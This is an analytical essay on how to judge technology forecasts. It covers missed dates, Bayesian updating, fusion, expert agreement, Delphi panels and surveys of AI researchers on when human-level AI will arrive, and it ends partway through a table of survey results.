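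The same ministry had succeeded a few years earlier. From 1976 to 1979 it brought five electronics companies together to improve memory chip manufacturing, and Mollick credits this programme with much of their later success against American rivals. Those companies were joining an existing trend and knew that customers would buy the product, whereas the Fifth Generation researchers had to guess which kind of machine would be useful in ten years.

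Computers now understand ordinary language, as many experts long expected. In 1962 the head of RCA's laboratories described one machine that would type what a person said, a second that would translate the text and a third that would read the translation aloud. In the late 1990s Bell called forecasts about speech "consistently wrong". Today a phone can do all three jobs using neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules people wrote.

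### Functions and devices

In each of these cases, experts correctly predicted that people would want a job done and that some machine would do it, but they predicted the wrong machine.

| Function | Device that failed to take over | What did the job |
|---|---|---|
| Large, fast memory | Magnetic cores | Semiconductor chips |
| Storage without moving parts | Magnetic bubbles | Flash memory |
| Much faster computing | Josephson junctions | Silicon, with many processors at once |
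| Video calls | Picturephone | Phones and laptops on the internet |
| Understanding language | Logic machines | Neural networks |

These are well-known failures, so they can't show how often a named device fails. Moore named one and was right: he expected silicon to remain the basic material. But some simple arithmetic suggests why functions are safer. Suppose four devices could each do a job, and each has a 30% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

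$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76$$

A forecast that names one device has a 30% chance of being right, and a forecast of the function has a 76% chance.

That advantage shrinks if all four devices face the same obstacle. Weather control is a function, and the RAND panel did not specify a method, but the enormous energy of the atmosphere is an obstacle to every known one. Weak demand can also be a common obstacle. If few passengers will pay for extra speed, a supersonic airliner's choice of engine hardly matters.

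Muehlhauser gives the four forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list that Albright's judges rated highest, and they fit this pattern fairly well. One was "pervasive business use of computers", which names no particular kind of computer. Another was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Light pipes, now called optical fibres, came to carry most of the traffic, but the forecast didn't depend on them because it said "perhaps". The other two did name devices, satellites and lasers, but engineers had already built both by 1967.

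An older forecast shows that a predicted function can arrive without the predicted devices. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had managed American wartime research, described a desk called the "memex" that would store a person's documents and link them together. Many people see it as the first vision of the World Wide Web, but Bell says none of the technology Bush outlined turned out as he had imagined.

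Forecasts of functions are safer partly because they are less specific. Almost any progress in electronics would have fulfilled the forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", and that forecast didn't help manufacturers choose what to build. The companies that invested in bubble memory were right that computers would need far more storage at a much lower price, but the price fell faster than they could match because other companies were making disks and silicon chips.

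## How much a missed date should lower confidence

RAND's panels had expected automatic translation and fusion power by the mid-1980s, but by 1990 neither had arrived. Translation arrived later, while fusion power still hasn't. A missed date is evidence that a technology will never arrive, but technologies that arrive late also miss their dates. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how far a missed date should lower confidence.

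As before, $p$ is the chance that a technology ever arrives, and $F$ is the chance that it has arrived by now if it ever does. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and half of the expected arrival times have passed, so $F$ is 0.5. Of 100 such technologies, 90 will arrive at some time, and 45 of those already have. Of the 55 that have not arrived, 45 will arrive later and 10 never will, so the chance that one of them will ever arrive is 45 out of 55, or 82%.

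The same reasoning works for any values. The chance that a technology will arrive but hasn't yet is $p(1-F)$. The chance that it is missing for either reason is $p(1-F) + (1-p)$, which simplifies to $1-pF$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$P(\text{ever, given nothing so far}) = \frac{p(1-F)}{1-pF}$$

| Share of expected arrival times passed ($F$) | Starting at $p$ = 0.7 | Starting at $p$ = 0.9 | Starting at $p$ = 0.99 |
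|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Three quarters | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Nine tenths | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Missing the median date should lower confidence only slightly. Someone who was initially 90% confident that a technology would arrive should still think it more likely than not until almost nine tenths of the predicted arrival dates have passed. Confidence should fall quickly only after that.

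The starting confidence matters at least as much as the delay. In conversation, 90% and 99% both mean "almost certainly", but after nine tenths of the expected arrival times have passed without success, they fall to 47% and 91%. This is easier to see in odds, which waiting without success multiplies by $1-F$, or 0.1 in this case. Odds of 9 to 1 (90%) fall to 0.9 to 1, while odds of 99 to 1 (99%) fall to 9.9 to 1, which is still slightly above 90%. No delay would lower the confidence of someone who started with $p$ at exactly 1.

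### The letter in the desk

Researchers in a delayed field often say that success has never been closer, while outsiders grow more doubtful that it will come at all. Both can be right, as a puzzle in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows. There is an 80% chance that a lost letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if it is, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. You open the drawers one at a time and find them empty.

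The easiest way to solve the puzzle is to imagine ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six remain, and four of those can be opened. The letter has a 4 in 6 chance of being in one of those four, and a 1 in 6 chance of being in the next drawer.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
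|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose a machine has eight possible designs and engineers have ruled out four. The engineers have good reason to be more hopeful about the fifth design than they were about the first, but a minister judging whether the machine will ever work has good reason to be less hopeful than at the start.

The engineers' hope grows only if each failure rules something out. Falk and colleagues also consider an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. Her failures lower both the chance that the letter is in the desk, which is 58% after eight searches, and the chance that the next search will find it, which falls from 10% to 7%. A research programme is in her position if its failures don't reveal which approach was wrong, or if there are so many approaches that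 eliminating a few hardly shortens the list.

People find this kind of reasoning hard. When Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk puzzle and a similar one about waiting for a late-night bus, only 12 realised that one chance falls while the other rises, and none got the numbers right. Many thought the search results were irrelevant, and one insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk was "80%, and that's it!" Drawing the two locked drawers helped a third of another group solve the desk puzzle, but none of them then solved the bus puzzle. Waiting for a technology is more like waiting for a bus, because nobody can see how much longer the wait might be.

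If each new attempt can look more promising than the last, it may make sense never to give up. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, analyse a model in which a researcher repeatedly chooses which projects to fund, and at most one of them can succeed. They prove that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until the innovation is found, even though it may never be. Real funders do stop, as those backing the breeder reactor did. But the result suggests that a field's persistence is weak evidence that it will succeed, because sensible researchers might persist either way.

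### Applying the formula to fusion

RAND's science panel gave a median date of 1986 for fusion power, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000. If these dates are read as points on $F$, half the expected arrival times had passed by 1986 and three quarters by 2000. Someone who in 1964 put the chance that fusion power would ever arrive at 0.9 would then have put it at 0.82 in 1986 and 0.69 in 2000. Going beyond 2000 requires a guess about the shape of the curve. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, fitted to the median and upper quartile gives an $F$ of about 0.92 by 2026, which lowers the chance to 0.41.

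This is only an illustration, because the quartiles aren't a probability distribution. Gordon and Helmer took from each expert the year by which fusion had an even chance of arriving, and the quartiles show how much those years differed. If every expert had answered 1986, the median and both quartiles would have been that year too. Anyone who read them as $F$ would have concluded in 1987 that fusion power was impossible, although each expert had given a 50% chance that it would take longer.

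Gordon and Helmer also asked respondents for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, which better reflects each person's own uncertainty. For events with median dates up to 2000, the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If fusion followed that pattern, its 90% year would have been about 2004.

These answers need a slightly different formula, because a 90% chance of arrival by 2004 already includes any doubt that fusion will ever come. It is a value of $pF$, not of $F$, so $p$ must be at least 0.9. Writing $G$ for $pF$, the updated chance is

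$$\frac{p-G}{1-G}$$

If $G$ is 0.9, someone who had put $p$ at 0.99 would lower it to 0.90 in 2004, and someone who had put it at 0.95 would lower it to 0.50. We can't tell from the panel's dates which starting value is closer to what its members believed.

### When the schedule was wrong

The arithmetic so far has taken $F$ as given. But a missed date may only mean that the schedule was too optimistic, and the records of old forecasts are good reason to suspect that.

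Suppose a forecaster puts $p$ at 0.9 and thinks two schedules are equally likely. On the fast one, 90% of the expected arrival times have passed by now, and on the slow one only 20% have. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 never arrive, and the other 900 divide equally between the schedules. Of the 450 on the fast schedule, 45 have yet to arrive, and of the 450 on the slow one, 360 have yet to arrive. So 505 technologies are still missing, and 405 of them, or 80%, will arrive. A forecaster who had considered only the fast schedule would be down to 47%. With both schedules in play, the missed date mostly lowers confidence in the fast schedule rather than in the technology's eventual arrival.

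This protection does not last. After some decades, 99% of the possible arrival times on the fast schedule and 90% of those on the slow one might have passed. About 50 of the 900 would still be due to arrive, along with the 100 that never will, so the chance of arrival would be 33%. The protection also applies only if the forecaster took the slow schedule seriously from the beginning. If forecasters could invent a slower schedule whenever a date passed, no delay would count against their forecast.

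Fusion officials did move to a slower schedule. GAO's *Fusion*, a late-1970s report to the US Congress by its auditors, says that Department of Energy officials were optimistic about commercially feasible fusion in the twenty-first century, but that similar predictions had already proved too optimistic. It adds that it was premature to assume researchers had identified all the problems. Schedules can't include problems nobody has discovered, which is a reason to give $F$ a long tail from the start.

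When experts replace a missed date with a later one, they provide a new $F$, but it should be paired with the reduced $p$. Each time a technology misses the median date of a fresh forecast, the odds that it will ever arrive fall by half. A $p$ that starts at 0.9 should fall to 0.82 after one miss, 0.69 after two and 0.53 after three. A survey that asks only for new dates hides this decline, because its latest median can suggest as much confidence as the original.

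### Progress during the delay

The formula uses only the fact that the technology hasn't arrived, but people usually know more than that. If researchers have passed an important milestone in the meantime, the odds of arrival should rise by a factor that depends on how much likelier the milestone was if the technology will eventually arrive than if it never will.

For fusion, a probability of 0.41 corresponds to odds of about 0.7 to 1. Suppose physicists were three times as likely to achieve ignition by 2022 in a world where fusion power eventually arrives as in one where it never does. The odds would then rise to 2.1 to 1, a probability of 0.68. The factor of three is invented, and a fusion engineer might defend a much higher or lower one. The factor would have to be about 13 to cancel the effect of the delay and return the probability to 0.9.

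Some milestones should have a factor close to 1, meaning they barely change confidence. The first breeder reactor showed that the physics worked, but it would have been almost as likely to succeed even if breeders were always going to cost too much. A milestone should raise confidence only if it removes an obstacle that might have stopped the technology.

At the other extreme, steady progress can make the years without success almost irrelevant. In 1990, 25 years after Moore's first forecast, nobody had made a chip with a billion transistors. This was no evidence against such a chip, because the trend put it well into the future, so no date had been missed. When progress is this steady, measuring its rate and extending it is better than counting the years without success.

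### Counting money instead of years

A forecast date usually assumes a certain level of effort. The RAND weapons panel gave one set of dates for ordinary progress and another for a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, it expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. It then gave a single date for each weapon, which required guessing whether the government would pay for a crash programme. Gordon and Helmer found that this guess made the forecasts about 30% less precise, so some of the disagreement about when a technology will arrive is disagreement about budgets.

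If arrival depends on effort, $F$ should depend on the money spent or the hours worked, not on the calendar. ERDA's 1976 fusion plan, for example, gave different dates for different levels of funding. Suppose an imaginary project has a similar plan and a $p$ of 0.9. Measured by the calendar, $F$ is 0.9, and the formula gives a 47% chance that the technology ever arrives. But its funders have spent so little that $F$ is only 0.3 when measured by money, which gives an 86% chance.

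This is a fair defence of an underfunded field, but it changes what the forecast means. The 86% is the chance that the technology arrives *if funding continues*. If the chance of that is 60%, the overall chance is about 52%, not much better than the estimate based on years alone. Advocates should also choose the measure before the date passes. A field that counted years while it was well funded can't fairly switch to counting money after it misses its date.

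### Davidson's method

All of this needs a starting $p$ and $F$, and nobody has a good source for either when a technology is unlike any before it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to forecast from little more than how long and how hard people have worked on a problem without solving it. The report was written for Open Philanthropy and is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

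The method starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every value of that chance is equally likely. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. Davidson counts 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research began as a field, to 2020. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036.

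Davidson rejects this answer because, in 1956, the rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting trials in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the problem would have changed.

The remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year, $1/N$, by looking at comparable efforts. After $n$ failed years, the chance for the next year is then

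$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Davidson's central choice for $N$ is 300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. Davidson compares this with ambitious goals that whole scientific fields have pursued, listing 11 that succeeded after a median of 75 years and allowing for the bias of having picked successes. Davidson also draws a comparison with notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and thinks any $N$ from 100 to 1,000 is reasonable.

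If $N$ is 300, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%. Sixty-four years of failure have lowered the annual chance by less than a fifth, because someone who expected the project to take very long learns little from decades of early failure.

Davidson also counts trials by effort. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers is a trial, the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system is a trial, it rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing fast, so this method counts many more trials before 2036 than counting calendar years would. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines the three measures, is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

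The basic form of this method assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying, so $p$ is 1. Davidson then adds a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and updates that chance on the failure to develop AGI by 2020, which is the same calculation as the formula at the start of this section.

| Chance of success in the first year | $F$ by 2020 | Chance that AGI is impossible, starting from 20% |
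|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.18 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.39 | 29% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.77 | 52% |

A missed date should lower confidence most among people who expected quick success. Davidson finds the jump to 52% implausible and takes it as a strong reason to avoid first-year chances as high as 1 in 20. That is reasonable for someone choosing a starting point in 2021, but anyone who really held the optimistic view in 1956 could not have reasoned this way. Given the evidence they had, they should have become much less confident by 2020.

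Davidson's estimates exclude evidence of how capable AI systems have become, which Davidson acknowledges some people will consider the most important evidence. The exclusion affects near-term estimates most. Someone in 2021 who was sure, from the state of the technology, that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025 would have cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Rapid progress in the same years would be a reason to raise the estimate, but the method cannot account for it.

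## What separated the technologies that arrived from the rest

Calculations based on missed dates treat all technologies alike, but computer chips and breeder reactors differed in ways people could have noticed at the time. The table compares twelve technologies. A technology counts as "arrived" if people routinely use it, no matter how late it came or which device does the job.

| Technology and date of forecasts | Agreement that it was coming | What happened | Main reason |
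|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, about 1901 | Strong among builders, weak among other scientists | Arrived | Better wing data, a way to steer, petrol engines |
| Cheap computers built from chips, 1965 | Strong, though many expected a plateau | Arrived | Costs kept falling, and sales paid for the next step |
| Automatic translation, 1964 | Fairly strong | Arrived late | Engineers switched to neural networks |
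| Correcting inherited diseases, 1964 | Strong on whether, divided on when | Arrived for some diseases | Doctors found a way to treat patients after birth |
| Cheap, efficient solar cells, 1977 | Fairly strong | Arrived late | Ordinary silicon cells kept getting cheaper |
| Video calls, 1964 | Strong at AT&T, unclear elsewhere | Arrived late | The internet made calls almost free |
| Fusion power, 1964 | Strong on whether, divided on when | Not yet | Unsolved engineering and uneven funding |
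| Breeder reactors, about 1970 | Almost unanimous among specialists | Built, but few buyers | Ordinary reactors were cheaper |
| Supersonic airliners, 1960s | Broad, with some dissent | Withdrawn after 27 years | Fuel costs, noise and cheap subsonic fares |
| Superconducting computers, 1975 | Divided | Not yet | Silicon improved too quickly |
| Regional weather control, 1964 | Strong on whether, divided on when | Not yet | Nobody found a method that works |
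| Permanent Moon base, 1964 | Strong | Not yet | Governments cut the budget |

Expert agreement does little to separate the two groups. It was strong or broad for five of the six technologies that people don't routinely use, and if anything weaker for the six that arrived.

The twelve cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. They are well documented, often because the technology succeeded or failed spectacularly, so the even split between arrivals and the rest is not an estimate of how often such technologies arrive. The evidence of agreement also varies in quality. RAND's panels answered questionnaires, whereas the best evidence of what breeder reactor specialists expected is official plans.

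### Five features and their exceptions

The next table counts how many technologies in each group had a given feature when the forecasts were made.

| Feature | Six that arrived | Six that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had shown that the principle works | 5 | 3 |
| A measured trend in cost or performance led towards it | 2 | 1 |
| Several independent routes could lead to it | 6 | 1 |
| Buyers existed at the likely price | 4 | 1 |
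| It could survive the loss of any one public programme | 6 | 4 |

A demonstration helps, but less than one might expect. The breeder, the supersonic aircraft and the superconducting switch all worked, but none led to a product that many people bought. Of the technologies that arrived, only the correction of inherited diseases had not been demonstrated by 1964, when nobody had yet altered a patient's genes. The count of five includes automatic translation because of a 1954 demonstration, but a stricter judge would leave translation out because the demonstration covered only about sixty Russian sentences.

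Few of the twelve technologies had a measured trend, because a product usually has no price to measure until somebody sells it. Chips and solar cells had one, and both arrived. Airliners had a trend in speed, but passengers cared more about fares. Fusion researchers later had an impressive trend in the state of the plasma, but not in the price of electricity. So a trend seems most useful when it measures what buyers pay for. The stronger evidence for trends comes from Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener's list, where forecasts about computing did far better than those about fields without measured trends.

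Having more than one independent route to success most clearly separates the technologies that arrived from the rest. Such a clean split is a reason for suspicion, because routes are easier to recognise once one of them has worked. The wording of the forecasts also affects the count, since a function such as "video calls" leaves more routes open than a device such as "breeder reactor". Fusion is the one exception, because it has not arrived despite having quite different magnetic and laser designs, but both designs face the same problems with materials and tritium.

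Four of the six technologies that arrived had buyers. The other two, powered flight and video calls, arrived after they became much better or cheaper than the first versions. Of the technologies that did not arrive, only the superconducting computer counts as having buyers, because the National Security Agency was already helping to pay for it. Fusion power and weather control do not count, because nobody could say what they would cost. The four-to-one split suggests that having buyers matters, but if it made no difference, a split at least that favourable would still occur about 12% of the time.

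The Moon base and Boeing's supersonic airliner failed because each depended on a single public programme. But several countries paid for fusion and breeder reactors, and neither came into wide use. It may matter more whether anyone other than a government will pay.

Three of the arrivals (chips, translation and solar cells) had a demonstration, several routes and buyers. None of the other six technologies met all three conditions. These conditions make a reasonable checklist, but it was easier to draw up with the outcomes known, and powered flight would have failed it in 1901.

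### What agreement adds

Experts presumably look at the same features when they form their opinions, so their confidence isn't entirely new evidence to someone who already knows that a technology has a working demonstration and willing buyers. It adds only what the experts know beyond those features, such as an obstacle that outsiders haven't noticed.

Nearly all of the twelve cases are technologies that experts believed in, so they can't show that agreement is worthless. A study of professional basketball players would have the same trouble showing that height matters, because nearly all of them are tall. The RAND list includes some items on which many panellists answered "never" or gave no date, and none of those has arrived. So agreement may help to rule out the least promising ideas, while the features do more to sort those that remain.

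### Why fifty experts are not fifty pieces of evidence

Suppose each expert's estimate misses the truth by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have correlation $r$. The error of the average of $n$ estimates then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

If the experts were independent, $r$ would be zero and the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent experts whose average would be equally accurate is therefore

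$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 50 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation $r$ of 0.5, fifty experts provide about as much information as two independent ones. A thousand provide about the same, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed $1/r$. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them remarkably low.

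The spread of experts' answers doesn't reveal an error they all share, because that error shifts every answer by the same amount. Suppose experts' dates typically miss by 20 years and the correlation between their errors, $r$, is 0.5. Fifty dates will then have a standard deviation of about 14 years. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide 14 by the square root of 50 and expect the average to miss by about two years, but it would typically miss by about 14.

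The formula applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no answers, but the same lesson applies. If one expert's "yes" multiplies the odds of arrival by 1.5, fifty independent ones would multiply them by more than 600 million. Two independent ones would multiply them by 2.25, which raises a 30% chance to 49%.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured $r$ in panels whose members had estimated some quantities with known true values. They recorded whether each estimate was too high or too low, then calculated how strongly the experts tended to err on the same side. In a panel of eight experts on how pollutants disperse, the average correlation was about 0.55. All eight erred on the same side for ten of the 23 known quantities, which would happen less than once on average if their errors were independent. Among five property investment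 managers, the average correlation was 0.32. Fifty experts would be worth about two independent ones at the first correlation and about three at the second.

Other panels looked more independent. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of them, which they remark is weaker dependence than many people would have expected. The panels where they could not reject it tended to have few known quantities, so the test may have missed some dependence. Nobody seems to have measured $r$ for forecasts of whether a technology will ever arrive, and 0.5 is an illustration.

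### Why experts err together

People tend to enter fields they believe in. Suppose half of 1,000 young physicists think a certain machine will work, and 20% of the believers and 5% of the doubters go to work on it. The field gains 100 believers and 25 doubters. A survey of the field would then find 80% agreement, although the whole group is evenly split and nobody has learned anything new. Doubters may also leave the field sooner.

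Delphi surveys provide some evidence of over-optimism among experts. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, analysed a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. Those who rated their knowledge higher were more optimistic, and among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes this to the experts' involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to realise an innovation and get people to adopt it. Most of the forecasts were still too recent to check, so the analysis shows that these experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but not whether they were too optimistic about what would happen.

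Funding adds to the optimism. Researchers who need money for a machine that doesn't exist yet have to promise something, and those who promise little may get none. Sociologists of science have studied the effects of such promises rather than their accuracy. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations attract resources and coordinate the work of many people, especially before there is a product to sell. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, goes further, treating promises as part of research itself. If they are right, researchers who make public forecasts about their own field are partly asking for support.

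Brown and Michael's main case is the transplanting of animal organs into people, part of a field where expectations had swung between hopes of revolution and despair. They note that the people involved know many earlier promises failed, but that people looking back on a successful technology tend to forget how uncertain it once was, which makes the next promise sound safer than it should.

Their account complicates Tichy's finding because they connect it with earlier research by Harry Collins and Donald MacKenzie, in which people further from the laboratory tended to underplay uncertainty. Both could be true, since a researcher may know what could go wrong in an experiment and still be naive about customers. The developers of the breeder reactor fit that description fairly well.

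Experts also read the same papers, which makes their opinions depend on one another. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this dependence. In the simplest case, each expert averages ten equally good studies, five shared by all the experts and five known only to that expert. The correlation between any two experts' errors is then exactly 0.5. One mistake about uranium could mislead breeder planners in several countries at once, so their agreement was not separate confirmation from each.

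### What feedback does to a panel

Delphi surveys add another source of dependence, because the organisers show each member what the others think. In 1968 RAND researchers tested the effect by asking students questions with known answers, such as the number of telephones in Africa. The students gave estimates, saw the group's median and quartiles, and then answered again (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*).

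The answers converged sharply, but accuracy improved only a little. On 220 questions, the median moved closer to the truth 89 times, moved further away 51 times and did not change 80 times, so 64% of the changes were improvements. Students who kept their first answer had usually been closer to the truth than those who changed, so the group tended to improve when the others moved towards the middle. But people moved towards the group's median much more strongly than towards the truth, and Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence".

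Before the feedback, questions with a wider spread of answers had larger errors on average, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the spread was a weak guide to the error on any single question. After the feedback, the group's error was larger for a given spread. A narrow range in a first round is therefore better evidence of accuracy than an equally narrow range in a last round.

Dalkey also asked some students for a range as well as a best guess. He combined the ranges into one distribution for the group, which was about three times as wide as the spread of best guesses. Most of the uncertainty was within each person's own opinion, rather than in the differences between people.

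These were students answering almanac questions, but later reviews of Delphi's accuracy are also fairly favorable. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of individual answers in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. An editors' note, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, adds that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out the conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the method help. Sackman had been harsher, and described the result of conventional Delphi as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The modest gain in accuracy is compatible with his view that the final consensus looks stronger than it is.

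Japan's tenth national survey, in 2014, shows how feedback affected experts' forecasts. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared its two rounds, which were held a month apart and covered 932 topics. Among people who answered both rounds, the range of predicted dates for technical realization narrowed on 38% of topics, and the range for use in society narrowed on 48%. The median date usually stayed the same. When it changed, it more often became later, typically by two or three years.

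Yokoo and Koshiba conclude that the second round had almost no effect on judgements about whether a topic would be realized. The few people who changed their answers almost all moved towards "will happen". On technical realization, 8% of the "won't happen" answers and 12% of the "don't know" answers became "will happen", while only about 0.2% of the "will happen" answers moved the other way. Little can have changed in the laboratories in a month, so most of these people were probably deferring to the majority. That may be sensible for someone who isn't sure, but it adds no evidence that the topic will be realized.

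The results depended more on who answered than on the feedback. Fewer than half of the first-round respondents took part in the second round. The first-round answers of those who stayed and those who dropped out differed more than the overall results did between rounds.

Averaging survey answers can also hide the views of the few well-informed respondents. Yokoo and Koshiba recall that an earlier survey took place a few months before physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some respondents had written comments that pointed to an early breakthrough, but the majority result did not reflect those comments.

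### The case for listening to insiders

Insiders can fairly answer that they know the obstacles best. Newcomb was a distinguished outsider, and he was wrong about flight partly because he had never landed a glider. Insiders can also point out that $r$ measures shared errors, not shared opinions. Astronomers, for example, agree almost perfectly about the date of the next eclipse because they are all right. The formula also doesn't measure how good each expert is, and two independent opinions from people who understand plasmas well could be very informative.

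If the people who have staked their careers on a technology began to say that it would never work, everybody else should take notice. Their agreement is weaker evidence, because doubters seldom join the field. Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders agree on 95% of the technologies that will arrive and also on 70% of those that never will. For a technology with an even chance of arriving, disagreement would lower the chance to 14%, while agreement would raise it only to 58%. In general, the more surprising it would be to hear insiders disagree, the less anyone learns from hearing them agree.

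### Whose agreement counts for more

Agreement is more informative when the experts who agree would have made different mistakes. If fifty experts fall into five groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors within a group and 0.1 between groups, their combined judgment is about as informative as that of five independent experts, compared with two if all fifty came from one group. Tichy similarly recommends a panel that mixes specialists with people who have other kinds of knowledge and other employers.

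For a power station, the other groups might include the electricity companies that would have to buy it, engineers working on a rival design, and materials scientists with no stake in either. Their agreement would have been valuable for the breeder reactor, because several of the people who expected to run one had doubts.

Agreement among rivals is useful evidence only if they have each reached their own conclusion. IBM's competitors in superconducting computers and the airlines that reserved supersonic aircraft were partly protecting themselves in case a competitor succeeded, which a company can do without thinking success is likely.

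Former sceptics are also good witnesses, because they had no wish to be persuaded and can often say which result changed their minds, so other people can check it. But anyone who counts these converts should also count the supporters who became sceptics, such as IBM's Robert Keyes, who favoured superconducting devices before he became known as a sceptic.

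## What this means for surveys of AI experts

AI researchers have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Since 2016, thousands of them have also answered surveys that include narrower forecasts, and we can now check some of those against what happened.

### The forecasts of 1956 to 1973

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original sources and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. By 1970 he had pushed back his date for a machine far cleverer than any person by 16 years, to about 1994.

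Some of the most quoted predictions are less extreme in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face, so he may not have meant that machines would match people at everything.

A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. According to the article, Minsky's colleagues thought 15 years was more realistic, but "all agreed that there would be such a machine". This would be a clear example of agreement on direction if the article were reliable, but Minsky denied making the prediction, another researcher complained of imaginary quotations, and the journalist got Alan Turing's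 first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI still fell well short of an adult's abilities in 2022, so more than half gave dates that were too early, much as RAND's panel did for its machine that could pass an IQ test. The organisers don't seem to have asked how confident anyone was.

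By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A survey's results would therefore have depended a good deal on the decade in which it was taken.

### A result that came from the wrong column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted one another and that their dates looked just like those given by non-experts and in past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They found no evidence for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

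The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently sorted the predictions by how each was justified, counting the 62 marked as resting on "expert authority" as expert predictions and the other 33 as non-expert. Good and four other forecasters were therefore counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

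| Who made the prediction | AI is 10 to 25 years away | AI is more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups look different. The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, as we would expect if people join a field because they believe in it. We can't tell from the table whether they were also the most accurate.

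### Who answers the large surveys, and what they are asked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey. They repeated the survey in 2022 and extended it to six conferences and journals in 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
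|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

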